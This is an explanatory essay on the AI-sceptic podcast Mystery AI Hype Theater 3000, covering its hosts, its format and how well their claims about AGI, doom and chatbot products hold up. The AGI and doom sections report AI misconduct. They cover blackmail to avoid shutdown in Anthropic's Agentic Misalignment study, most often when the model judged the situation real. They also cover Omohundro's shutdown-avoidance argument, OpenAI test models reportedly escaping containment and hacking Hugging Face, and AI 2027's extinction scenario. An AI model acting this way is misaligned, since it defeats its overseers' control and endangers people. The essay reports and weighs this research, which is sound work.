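# Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna

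## What is the show, and how does an episode work?

*Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* is a livestream and podcast about artificial intelligence, hosted by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They pick an article, research paper, company blog post or video that they think overstates what AI can do or will become, then read it aloud and make fun of it as they go. They call the piece the "artifact" and the overstatement "AI hype", though they and their targets disagree about what counts as overstatement. The first stream went out on 31 August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Episode 89, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, came out on 24 November 2026, so the show has averaged roughly one episode every two and a half weeks.

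### The hosts and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Her technical work is on grammars that computers can use across many languages, and on computational semantics, the study of how to represent meaning in software. She told Justin Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, that since about the end of 2016 she has also studied how language technology affects society. Both interests led her to the problem of people's misconceptions about what language models are doing.

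Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and, according to 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley. She first studied social media and social movements, then moved to machine learning datasets and the people who label them. She used to work at Google.

DAIR is the research institute that Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded in 2021. Its projects include the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own workplaces. Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) links to the project. DAIR runs the channel that carries the stream and keeps the video archive, and each episode ends with a request for donations to the institute. Gebru hosted episode 30 of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2024) in Bender's place.

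Most of what the hosts discuss involves large language models, which are programs that predict text. Developers feed a model an enormous amount of writing, split into words and pieces of words, and adjust billions of internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. To produce a reply, the program computes probabilities for the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude go through further training, some of it on people's ratings of answers and some on problems whose solutions a computer can check. People who agree on how these systems work still disagree about whether a system that has become very good at prediction understands anything. Bender and Hanna say it does not.

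Bender had published that view before the show existed. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (writing as Shmargaret Shmitchell), warned about the energy that ever larger models consume, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and readers who mistake their fluent output for meaning. A "stochastic parrot" is the paper's metaphor for a language model, which strings together likely sequences of words without reference to what they mean. The paper made news before it was published. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team, and managers there asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She left in December 2020, in what Google called a resignation and she called a firing. In 2023 Bender told Hendrix that she still got a lot of pushback over the paper but not much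 over the show.

### From a group chat to a podcast

Bender and Hanna knew each other from joking on Twitter. In 2020 Bender joined a group that included Hanna and met weekly on Zoom to write about the data and tests used in machine learning. The group wrote two papers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, with Deb Raji as lead author, criticised the use of a few standard tests as measures of general ability. The hosts call it the Grover paper, after a *Sesame Street* story in which Grover visits an "everything" museum and finds a door marked "everything else" that leads outside. *Data and its (dis)contents*, with Amandalynne Paullada as lead author, surveyed criticisms of how the field collects and uses data. After finishing the papers, the five members kept their group chat going and scoffed at bad claims about AI there.

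The idea for the show came up in a group chat. In the third-birthday episode (2025), Bender recalled asking what to do about a hype-filled talk that existed only as a video. Someone named Meg, most likely Mitchell, suggested giving it the *Mystery Science Theater 3000* treatment. Then Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, published a blog post called "Can machines learn how to behave?", with an estimated reading time of an hour on Medium. Bender usually responded to such posts in a series of tweets, but this one was too long for that, so she asked the chat who would join her in responding aloud, and Hanna volunteered.

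Bender and Hanna had no plan for a series. Hanna had watched *Mystery Science Theater 3000* for years, but Bender had never seen it. Hanna was still learning to use Twitch, the streaming site, and had to download new software and figure it out during the first broadcast. They took three streams to get through Agüera y Arcas's post, and in *"Can Machines Learn To Behave?" Part 2* (Bender and Hanna, 2022) they were still in the middle of it. A radio producer, Christie Taylor, later edited the recordings into a podcast, and the first episode reached podcast apps on 31 May 2023. Ozzy Llinas Goodman now produces the podcast.

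In the original television show, a man and his robot companions sit through bad old films and talk over them. Bender and Hanna also heckle together, but nearly all their artifacts are text. Unlike a film, a blog post has to be read aloud before anyone can interrupt it, so listeners hear a good deal of the target's own wording. That is fairer to the target than a hostile summary, although the hosts still choose which paragraphs to read. At a book event in Seattle, Anna Lauren Hoffmann noted that the television characters are prisoners who have to watch, and asked why Bender and Hanna do it by choice. Bender answered that they choose to make the podcast, but nobody chose to live through the hype.

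### An episode from start to finish

Episode 85 of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), is typical. The hosts recorded it on 8 September 2026 and released it nine days later. It runs just under 57 minutes. Hanna opens with a set script, promising "catharsis in this age of AI hype", in words that have hardly changed since *"Can Machines Learn To Behave?" Part 1* (2022). Bender follows with the show's working rule, to always read the footnotes. They then introduce the episode's artifacts, two long posts on superhuman AI, one by Bill Gates and one by Mark Zuckerberg. The month before, they had discussed a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world had already entered "the Singularity", the supposed point at which machine progress escapes human control.

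The hosts take turns reading a paragraph and interrupting each other. In the previous episode, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Working 9 to Hype* (2026), recorded on 10 August, the main artifact was "From Hierarchy to Intelligence", an essay by Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha about running the payments company Block with AI in place of layers of managers. Block had just laid off about 4,000 people. Some of the interruptions are only jokes, including several minutes of them about a passage on eight Roman soldiers sharing a tent. Others are arguments against the essay. When it treats payment records as the truth about people's lives, Hanna objects that many people use Block's Cash App because they have no bank account, so the records partly reflect what the company offers. Bender objects that the essay equates the documents a worker leaves behind with the work.

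Viewers type comments throughout, and the hosts read out the ones they like. In episode 84, one viewer settled how to pronounce "holacracy". Another, who is disabled and uses voice-to-text, described having to explain to a boss why keystroke tracking produced a low productivity score. The hosts were then reading an Ars Technica report on 26 employees who accuse Meta of using AI tools to choose whom to lay off. The employees say this counted against people with disabilities and people on leave. Meta says people made those decisions. The hosts read out its denial too, though Bender added that she hoped the company would lose.

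Neither episode had a guest, but many others do. Guests tend to know the field the artifact concerns. Michelle Mahon of National Nurses United discussed chatbots in nursing, and the memoirist and short-story writer Carmen Maria Machado discussed automated writing. DAIR's summaries of the episodes up to early 2025 mention nobody who came to defend an artifact. Bender has debated opponents elsewhere, including the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck.

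The last part of the show is Fresh AI Hell, a quick run through recent news items that the hosts find absurd or harmful. It dates from around the fourth or fifth episode. Bender gives Hanna a scene and often a musical style, and Hanna improvises an introduction. In August, Hanna had to play a corporate "intelligence" reaching out through its workers, in the style of slow 1960s psychedelia, and managed a few bars of "Purple Haze". The two items in episode 85 were a mathematician's complaint that OpenAI had tried to take credit for his work and a journal article on how language models affect language change. The hosts follow the bad news with a "palate cleanser", something they are glad about. In September it was a ban on AI in New York City schools. Hanna signs off by telling everyone to stay out of AI Hell.

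Working live makes the show quick and sometimes careless. In episode 84, Hanna rightly asked for the study behind a Forbes article that called AI "almost green". The hosts traced it to TRG Data Centers, could not open the original, and moved on. When a viewer asked whether the article's author had used a particular critic's calculator, Hanna said "Probably, yeah." A few minutes later, Bender wondered whether a tweet by Altman was fake, decided it was probably real, and did not pursue it.

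### What the hosts collect, and how many people listen

Bender keeps a spreadsheet of links for Fresh AI Hell. In *Fresh AI Hell, Wrapped*, published at the end of 2025, Hanna, Muldowney and Bender (2025) counted 2,154 links in the spreadsheet, of which 1,149 pointed to items published that year. They had discussed 190 of that year's items on air, about one in six. An item can have more than one tag. The most common tag was "Accountability/Good pushback", with 133 items. Education had 95, the information ecosystem 85, policy and law 77, and "It's Alive!" 72.

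The same newsletter ranked the year's ten most-heard episodes, without giving the number of listens for any of them.

| Rank | Episode | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book launch, 8 May | Vauhini Vara | The hosts' own book |
| 2 | 56, AGI: "Imminent", "Inevitable", and Inane | None | *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI catastrophe |
| 3 | 60, Vibe Coding: Four Security Nightmares in a Trenchcoat | Susanna Cox | Code written by chatbots |
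| 4 | 58, "Like Magic Intelligence in the Cloud" | None | A video by Altman and the designer Jony Ive |
| 5 | 62, The Robo-Therapist Will See You Now | Maggie Harrison Dupré | Chatbots sold as therapy |
| 6 | 61, Winning the Race to Hell | Sarah Myers West and Kate Brennan | The White House's AI Action Plan |
| 7 | 65, Crunching the Numbers | Decca Muldowney | AI in data journalism |
| 8 | 54, "AI" Agents, A Single Point of Failure | Margaret Mitchell | Software agents |
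| 9 | 59, Et Tu, American Federation of Teachers? | Charles Logan | AI in schools |
| 10 | 57, The "AI"-Enabled Immigration Panopticon | Petra Molnar | Border surveillance |

The available audience figures come from the hosts. In September 2025, Hanna said the show had been downloaded 250,000 times since it began, including 124,000 times that year, and that listening had jumped after the book came out. DAIR's undated page *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* lists over 230,000 downloads and listeners in 170 countries. Hanna's total averages about 4,000 downloads for each of the 63 episodes then available. That is a respectable audience for an hour of people reading corporate blog posts aloud, though tiny compared with the reach of the companies that publish them. One person can download many episodes, so the total doesn't show how many people listen, and it leaves out anyone who watches the stream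 or the video archive.

The book is *The AI Con*, published in May 2025. The hosts had first met in person only that March. They say that making the podcast made the book much easier to write, and in a favourable review, *The ouroboros of hype*, Walters (2025) traces its "rollicking tone" to the show. The hosts also publish the same kind of commentary in a newsletter, often with Decca Muldowney, a former investigative journalist who fact-checked the book. In a typical issue, *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) praised one film in which Bender appears and sharply criticised another. The hosts first recorded the podcast together in person in Brooklyn on 30 April 2026, with an artifact about the "moral education" of Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

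### Ridicule as praxis

The hosts' slogan for their method is "ridicule as praxis", praxis meaning theory put into action. One argument for ridicule is that it helps critics keep going. Bender told Hendrix that picking through Agüera y Arcas's post in writing would have been too tiring, but doing it aloud with a friend was fun. She also passed on a journalist's remark that plenty of people earn a living putting out hype and nobody gets paid to combat it. If that is roughly right, critics need a method they can keep up unpaid, and the show has lasted more than four years. The radio programme Techtonic's *Let's all ridicule AI* (2026) similarly recommends mockery as a way to stay sane. These are good reasons for critics to enjoy themselves, but not much evidence that ridicule changes anyone else's mind.

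The hosts do think mockery works on other people. A company manifesto is powerful partly because it makes a certain future sound settled, and it is harder to be awed by one after hearing two people laugh at it. In the show's birthday episode, Hanna told a parent that making fun of chatbots is effective because "kids know what's not cool". Bender compared the public of 2022 to a population with no immunity to a new virus, and the show to a vaccine.

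Her comparison has a counterpart in psychology. Since William McGuire's experiments in the 1960s, researchers have studied "inoculation", in which people meet a weak form of a misleading argument together with its refutation and so resist it better later. Reading a claim aloud and answering it on the spot looks much like this. But inoculation works through the refutation, so it would be a stretch to treat these results as evidence that the laughter helps. Testing that would mean comparing listeners who heard the jokes with listeners who heard the same rebuttal without them, and recruiting people who did not already agree with the hosts.

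The hosts have only anecdotal evidence of the show's influence, and they don't oversell it. Bender said in 2023 that she had heard of people sending episodes to decision-makers. "Sparks of AGI", a paper in which Microsoft researchers reported early signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, cited a 1994 letter defending claims about race and IQ. The hosts attacked the citation, and Hanna recalled that the paper's lead author had got in touch about removing it. Bender immediately said that she could not credit the show, because she had also been complaining about the citation on Twitter.

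Bender and Hanna's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* can be hard for new listeners to follow. One Apple Podcasts reviewer, who clearly sympathises with the hosts, complained that they trade inside knowledge without organising it for the audience, when too many people need the scam explained plainly. The hosts seem to accept some of this criticism. In September 2025, Bender said they had been discussing short explainers for newcomers.

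Some people on Twitter objected that a fair critic would first grant that the technology is impressive. Hanna replied in 2023 that AI already has legions of people celebrating it, and "We don't have to celebrate it to criticize them." She seems right that critics don't owe AI praise, and the complaint that Meta's layoffs penalised people on medical leave can be judged without any view on how capable the software is. But her reply doesn't work for the many artifacts that contain claims about what a system can do, because the system's successes are part of the evidence for whether those claims are overstated. By 2025 the hosts were calling the question about AI's good uses tedious, which is understandable after a book tour, but sometimes it has to be answered to determine whether something is hype.

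The hosts say openly that they look for the worst artifacts. This lets them show that a bad argument exists and why it fails, and when the writer is Gates, Zuckerberg or the White House, the argument matters even if it isn't typical. But listeners can't tell from these choices how common such arguments are, or whether better ones exist for the same conclusion. The spreadsheet doesn't fix this, because it is mostly in English and holds whatever the hosts, their friends and some listeners happened to come across. Hanna and colleagues call it "far from comprehensive". Bender has the impression that the items have shifted since 2022, from terrible ideas that someone was proposing to ones that someone had already carried out. She may well be right, but she also became more systematic about saving links in 2025, so the longer list for that year is weak evidence of how much such items increased.

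## What do the hosts say about AGI and AI doom, and does it hold up?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, though no definition satisfies everyone. Bender and Hanna doubt that it is coming, or that the idea is even coherent. Their case has five parts:

- Language models produce fluent text, and people mistake fluent text for thought.
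- "AGI" has no sound definition, and attempts at one borrow from IQ testing.
- "Doomers", who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, and "boosters", who expect it to be a great good, share a belief in inevitable, autonomous, powerful AI.
- There is no real evidence for the catastrophes.
- Talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are happening now.

These claims depend on each other less than the hosts suggest. Someone could accept that chatbots understand nothing and still worry about what companies connect them to.

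### Fluent text and thought

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who talk through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts in to impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person reports an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has observed only signals, never bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the language means.

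*AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI, tried to sidestep this dispute with a footnote inviting readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands". In *AGI*, their episode on the scenario, Bender and Hanna (2025) rejected the swap. Bender said it matters a great deal whether people take the output at face value or know that it is synthetic text. She is right about readers, especially those asking for medical advice. But *AI 2027* forecasts what such systems will do, and a program that breaks into a bank does the same damage whether or not it understands anything.

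The octopus argument also applies less well to newer models. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn meaning if its training included something besides form, such as computer code paired with tests of what the code should do. Developers now train models in much this way, using problems with checkable answers. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile essay on the hosts' book by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, similarly criticizes them for discussing text prediction while ignoring what models gain from later training. The essay's claim that neurons "work the same" as a language model is too loose to prove much. Still, the hosts need a further argument to show that a model trained partly by predicting text cannot reason.

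### "Sparks of AGI" and the 1994 letter

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long paper about an early version of GPT-4. They tested the model on problems in mathematics, coding, law and medicine, and had it write graphics code to draw a unicorn. They concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. Two weeks later, the hosts criticized the paper in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), whose notes advise listeners to check the citations.

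Bubeck's team cited a 1997 journal editorial for its definition of intelligence as a very general ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. The editorial reprinted a letter published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, written by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson and signed by 52 researchers. The letter was part of the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, and it also put the average IQ of Black Americans at about 85, against 100 for white Americans. According to Hanna, Bubeck responded by getting in touch about removing the citation.

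The hosts were right to object, and the authors should have read what they were citing. But the citation has little effect on the paper's findings, because none of the tests relies on the letter's claims about race. A better version of the objection is that IQ research relies on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Nobody was entitled to assume the same of GPT-4, which could pass a bar exam and then botch simple arithmetic, so its test scores may predict much less about its other abilities than a person's would.

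*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also draws on intelligence testing. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies many modern IQ tests. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 returned to definitions of AGI in December 2025. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a vague word can still name something real, since things can explode without anyone precisely defining "explosion". That seems correct, but it doesn't support announcements that AGI has arrived. It was fair for Bender and Hanna to criticize Blaise Agüera y Arcas's claim that AGI was "already here" in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), because whether the claim is true depends almost entirely on the definition.

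In March 2025, at the Computer History Museum in California, Bender and Bubeck debated whether language models really understand. Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, argued that they do, and Bender argued that they don't. In September 2026, the podcast linked to the recording alongside the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's complaint about OpenAI and credit.

### The mathematics of 2026

Credit matters a lot to mathematicians, but a proof can be correct even if a company behaves badly over it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof dates from 18 October, and a version in Lean, a proof language in which a computer checks the logic of every step,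 followed the next day. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI came in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

Several of the show's usual objections don't apply to a Lean-checked proof of an open conjecture. A human reader can project meaning onto fluent nonsense, but Lean rejects a proof with a gap however well it reads. In the May 2026 episode about Senator Bernie Sanders, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna made two good points about benchmarks, that the answers may have been in the training data and that a high score may be weak evidence of the ability to do real work. But the proof of an open conjecture couldn't have been in the training data, and proving conjectures is the real work of a mathematician.

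In the *AI 2027* episode, Hanna called it "really bonkers" to think that AI science has any bearing on how real science is done. That claim is now false for mathematics. The proofs don't show that the models are conscious, or that they could run a laboratory or a company, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. But the view that language models only imitate the look of reasoning gave no reason to expect these proofs, which counts against it.

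### *AI 2027* after twenty months

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In their story, a company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up AI research, and each generation helps build a better one. During 2027 the agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task. In one of two endings, the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon that spreads unnoticed, then send drones after the survivors.

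The hosts called AI 2027 bad science fiction with invented numbers and objected to its treatment of China. Hanna, who studies protest, also objected to its politics. She thought its 10,000-person "anti-AI" march in Washington was both small and implausible, because people march about jobs and the economy, not about a technology by itself. A viewer noted that the word "union" never appears. Bender's best catch was that one of the AI agents reasons about how little of the "light cone", the part of the universe a civilisation could ever reach, it would lose by delaying space colonisation. The scenario gives its imagined superhuman mind the opinions of its authors' own circle.

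The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have a mixed record:

- **Coding tests.** The authors expected agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. Leading models were then at about 75%. By May 2026 Hanna was reading out a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the forecast was late by less than a year.
- **Computing power.** The story's first big model takes 3 × 10²⁷ operations to train. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of that year's Claude models took under 10²⁶, less than a thirtieth as much. The authors were too high, at least for Anthropic, but the company got very capable models anyway. Hanna had doubted the scenario because companies seemed to be cutting back on data centres. They went on to spend far more.
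- **AI speeding up AI research.** This is the heart of the story. The evaluator METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.
- **Politics.** Hanna did better than the forecasters. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure on the subject, and opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

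The catastrophe isn't due until later, so nobody can judge that part yet. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says experts first moved their AGI forecasts later and then, from late 2025, faced a lot of new evidence of acceleration. He finds that evidence less decisive than it looks because models still struggle with messy real-world tasks. That view seems reasonable. In April 2025 the hosts dismissed the premises as too silly to debate, but they look wrong about the central one, that AI would start to speed up AI research.

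The charge that the authors treat AGI as inevitable is only partly fair. Bender read out their statement that events could run up to five times slower or faster than their median guess. The authors also wanted concrete predictions so that people could later check who was right. But a polished story with one timeline and a moving chart leaves a stronger impression than a sentence about uncertainty in an expandable box.

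### Altman's singularity

On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The hosts responded in an episode recorded on 3 August, *Rumors of a Singularity Have Been Grossly Exaggerated*. Their newsletter describes the episode's subject as claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness".

They were right about Altman's claim, and many people who take AI more seriously agreed with them. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) objected that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Altman seems to have retreated since. In December, five months after he said the singularity had begun, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", Tom Sanders reported in Newsweek (*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026).

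However, consciousness is a distraction here, because machine progress could escape human control without any machine feeling anything. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, recount that two OpenAI models in a security test got out of their sealed environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their reading list, the hosts recommend an article by Eryk Salvaggio that argues against the idea that the models "escaped containment". The word "escaped" is debatable, and OpenAI was responsible for its own test, but another company was still hacked. Riemer and Peter report the hack and still reject Altman's conclusion.

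### Two sides of one coin

*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a reading list, quotes their book's central claim that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin". On this view, both groups think that AI development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people make the right choices.

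The middle part of this is accurate, and it explains why people who warn of extinction so often found or join AI companies. In his December interview, for example, Altman predicted nanobots and a space elevator, then said that governments would need to limit how fast AI may improve itself. Someone who gives such a warning is also telling investors that the product is extraordinary.

The hosts' argument is weakest on inevitability. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said on Sanders's panel that he hopes to "change course". Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can't believe it is inevitable, or they would have no reason to campaign. The hosts also want people to refuse the technology. In August, Bender (2026) urged readers to leave an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance. On whether companies should be building this technology,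 she is closer to Tegmark than to its boosters.

The hosts explain the shared belief with TESCREAL, an acronym that Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a family of ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, followers of the first four look forward to people or their successors moving beyond human biology and spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who don't exist yet. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to eugenics and argue that they drive the pursuit of AGI.

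This is useful as history, because many of the people and much of the money in AI safety do come from these circles, and *AI 2027* is full of their ideas. But it is a weak rebuttal. Bentham's Bulldog points out that a eugenicist coining "transhumanism" is little evidence about whether longtermism is true, and that effective altruists fund charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. Many people who worry about AI also don't rely on longtermism. If advanced AI might kill everyone now alive, even someone who cares nothing about the year 3000 has reason to worry.

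### Is there evidence for doom?

In their book, the hosts call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios "thin" and then "nonexistent". The Sanders episode is the best place to test this, because the hosts were discussing a video and played recordings of the researchers making their own arguments.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued roughly that the worry is about agents, meaning systems that act on their own. Companies are openly trying to build agents that can do everything people do, he said, and they understand little about how these systems work. If the companies succeed, people may lose power over the future and eventually the resources they need to live, much as other species did when humans wanted their habitat. Tegmark added an older argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because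 it can't reach the goal if it is off.

Hanna answered that intelligence doesn't automatically lead to domination, and that humans in particular like to put animals in cages. This is a good reply to Tegmark's story about a trip to the zoo, but it doesn't address Omohundro's argument, which requires no urge to dominate. To mock the ranking of species by intelligence, Bender said that viruses and bacteria can "take us out" too. Her point better supports the other side, because it means that something can be very dangerous without understanding anything. She also described agents as text machines connected to other software, taking "random actions" in the world, which doesn't sound safe either.

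Tegmark's evidence was an experiment in which an AI resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Bender said that Anthropic had done some interactive fiction with Claude. She was right that the company and the emails were made up, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other options. But in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran the scenario many times on 16 models from several developers, and Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs. In a variant that prompted Claude to consider whether it was in a test, it chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 7% of those where it said it was a test. If it had been playing along with a story, one would expect something closer to the reverse. This is evidence of a tendency that would be dangerous in a more capable system with real access, but it is far from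 evidence that humanity will die out.

Nathalie Maréchal, the episode's guest, spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that such fears are "cuckoo". No such consensus exists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of the researchers invited didn't respond, and expertise in building AI isn't expertise in forecasting its effects, so the results alone aren't a reason for alarm, but they do show that many published AI researchers take the risk seriously.

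Maréchal had a stronger argument about blame. She said nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if the bombs made the decisions, while talk of rogue AI draws attention away from the people who build, sell and deploy it. Some of that talk does, but Krueger focused on the companies' choices, and Bender admitted that he sounded as if he were holding them to account.

### Does doom talk distract people?

Gebru told Wired that the doom talk is "meant to distract us". Her claim about motive is hard to check, but the effect on the public can be tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then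 said how worried they were about various harms. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of concern and worrying about extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about senators' time, journalists' assignments and research grants, which are limited. Maréchal complained about the money that effective altruists put into elections, fellowships and think tanks, and an experiment with headlines can't measure the effects of that spending.

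The hosts' own examples don't support their case very well, however. Bender recalled that one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine AI Insight Forums was entirely about extinction risk, which left eight for other subjects. Sanders has spent the past year on both extinction risk and harms to workers. A few weeks before his panel, he held an event with union leaders that Maréchal attended and thought "really on point". In the newsletter, *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney, 2025) criticised a report from Sanders's Senate committee that predicted the loss of nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The report had serious faults, because the committee used ChatGPT for the analysis and didn't speak to workers facing displacement. But Muldowney also liked several of its recommendations, including a 32-hour week and a "robot tax", so Sanders's concern about extinction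 hasn't stopped him from proposing help for workers.

The hosts treat such politicians as allies who have been fooled, but they are harsher about the advisers. The notes to the November 2026 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 accuse top Democrats of responding to voters' rejection of data centres by moving closer to the tech industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". The episode's sources covered both the party's discussions of AI safety and a permitting bill that critics call a giveaway to data-centre companies. Lumping these together is a mistake, because faster permits help the companies build, whereas many safety proposals would slow them down. A voter who dislikes faster permits might well want those safety proposals.

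### The charge of denialism

In 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is "fake and it sucks". In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) objected that Newton had misdescribed both the sceptics and their views. Bentham's Bulldog is harsher about Bender and Hanna, saying that they describe the AI of 2020, ignore the other side's arguments and admit to not using the tools.

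Parts of this are unfair. The essay calls it contradictory to say both that AI is useless and that it replaces writers, but an employer can replace a good writer with a bad machine. A critic doesn't need a ChatGPT account to object to how a company treats its data workers. When reviewers called a documentary the hosts admired outdated, Muldowney and Bender replied that historical context does not expire when the industry changes its marketing, and they are right about the history of eugenics.

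Claims about what AI can do go out of date very quickly. In the May episode, the hosts played Krueger's statement that leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code. Hanna called it "bullshit" and asked for evidence, which was a reasonable request. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. Bender said in the same May episode that superintelligence is "never gonna happen", but no one has an argument that would justify "never".

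Most of the hosts' case for refusing AI doesn't depend on denying that it works. Their objections to surveillance, layoffs and the concentration of power would be more urgent if the systems worked well.

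## What do they say about chatbots sold for therapy, coding and public services?

Bender and Hanna make the same argument about nearly every chatbot product. They say a company sells a text generator as a replacement for a skilled person, and the product fails in ways the buyer doesn't notice, often because someone else has to use it. Employers then use it to cut jobs, lower pay or keep workers in line, which they can do whether or not it works.

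Since the show began, the hosts' claims about whether these tools work have become much harder to defend for some products. Their separate claims about who gains or loses from the tools have held up better.

### Tessa and the helpline

In *Beware The Robo-Therapist*, Bender and Hanna (2023) and Hannah Zeavin, a historian of teletherapy, read NPR's report on the closure of a telephone helpline run by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. In 2023 the helpline had six paid staff, a couple of supervisors and up to 200 volunteers. Calls had risen during the pandemic, and the staff burned out and voted to unionise. Managers then told them that NEDA would replace the helpline with a chatbot called Tessa around 1 June.

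NEDA had withdrawn Tessa by the time Bender and Hanna recorded the episode on 8 June. Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot, and it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, count calories and measure her body fat with calipers. NEDA disputed her account, then deleted its denial after seeing her screenshots.

Bender was puzzled, because Tessa was supposed to give only answers that its designers had written in advance. She guessed that the company behind it had since added a language model, which was at least close to right. NPR's Kate Wells reported that the company, Cass, had added generative AI in an upgrade, so people with eating disorders got a different product from the one researchers had tested.

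Some evidence supported the original Tessa. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. The chatbot group became modestly less preoccupied with weight and shape. Bender objected that the trial didn't compare Tessa with trained volunteers, which was the choice NEDA faced.

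The hosts saw the closure as retaliation against the union. NEDA denied it, and one of its vice-presidents said that volunteers without crisis training exposed the charity to legal liability. Zeavin doubted this, since she had trained for four months before answering calls on a rape crisis line, but she admitted she didn't know NEDA's own rules. The timing is suspicious, though an overwhelmed charity could also have closed its helpline for reasons unrelated to the union.

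Hanna argued more broadly that the threat of replacement affects employees no matter how well the software works. "It doesn't actually matter whether it does a good job or not," she said. NEDA, for example, closed the helpline even though Tessa had failed within days.

### Chatbots as therapists

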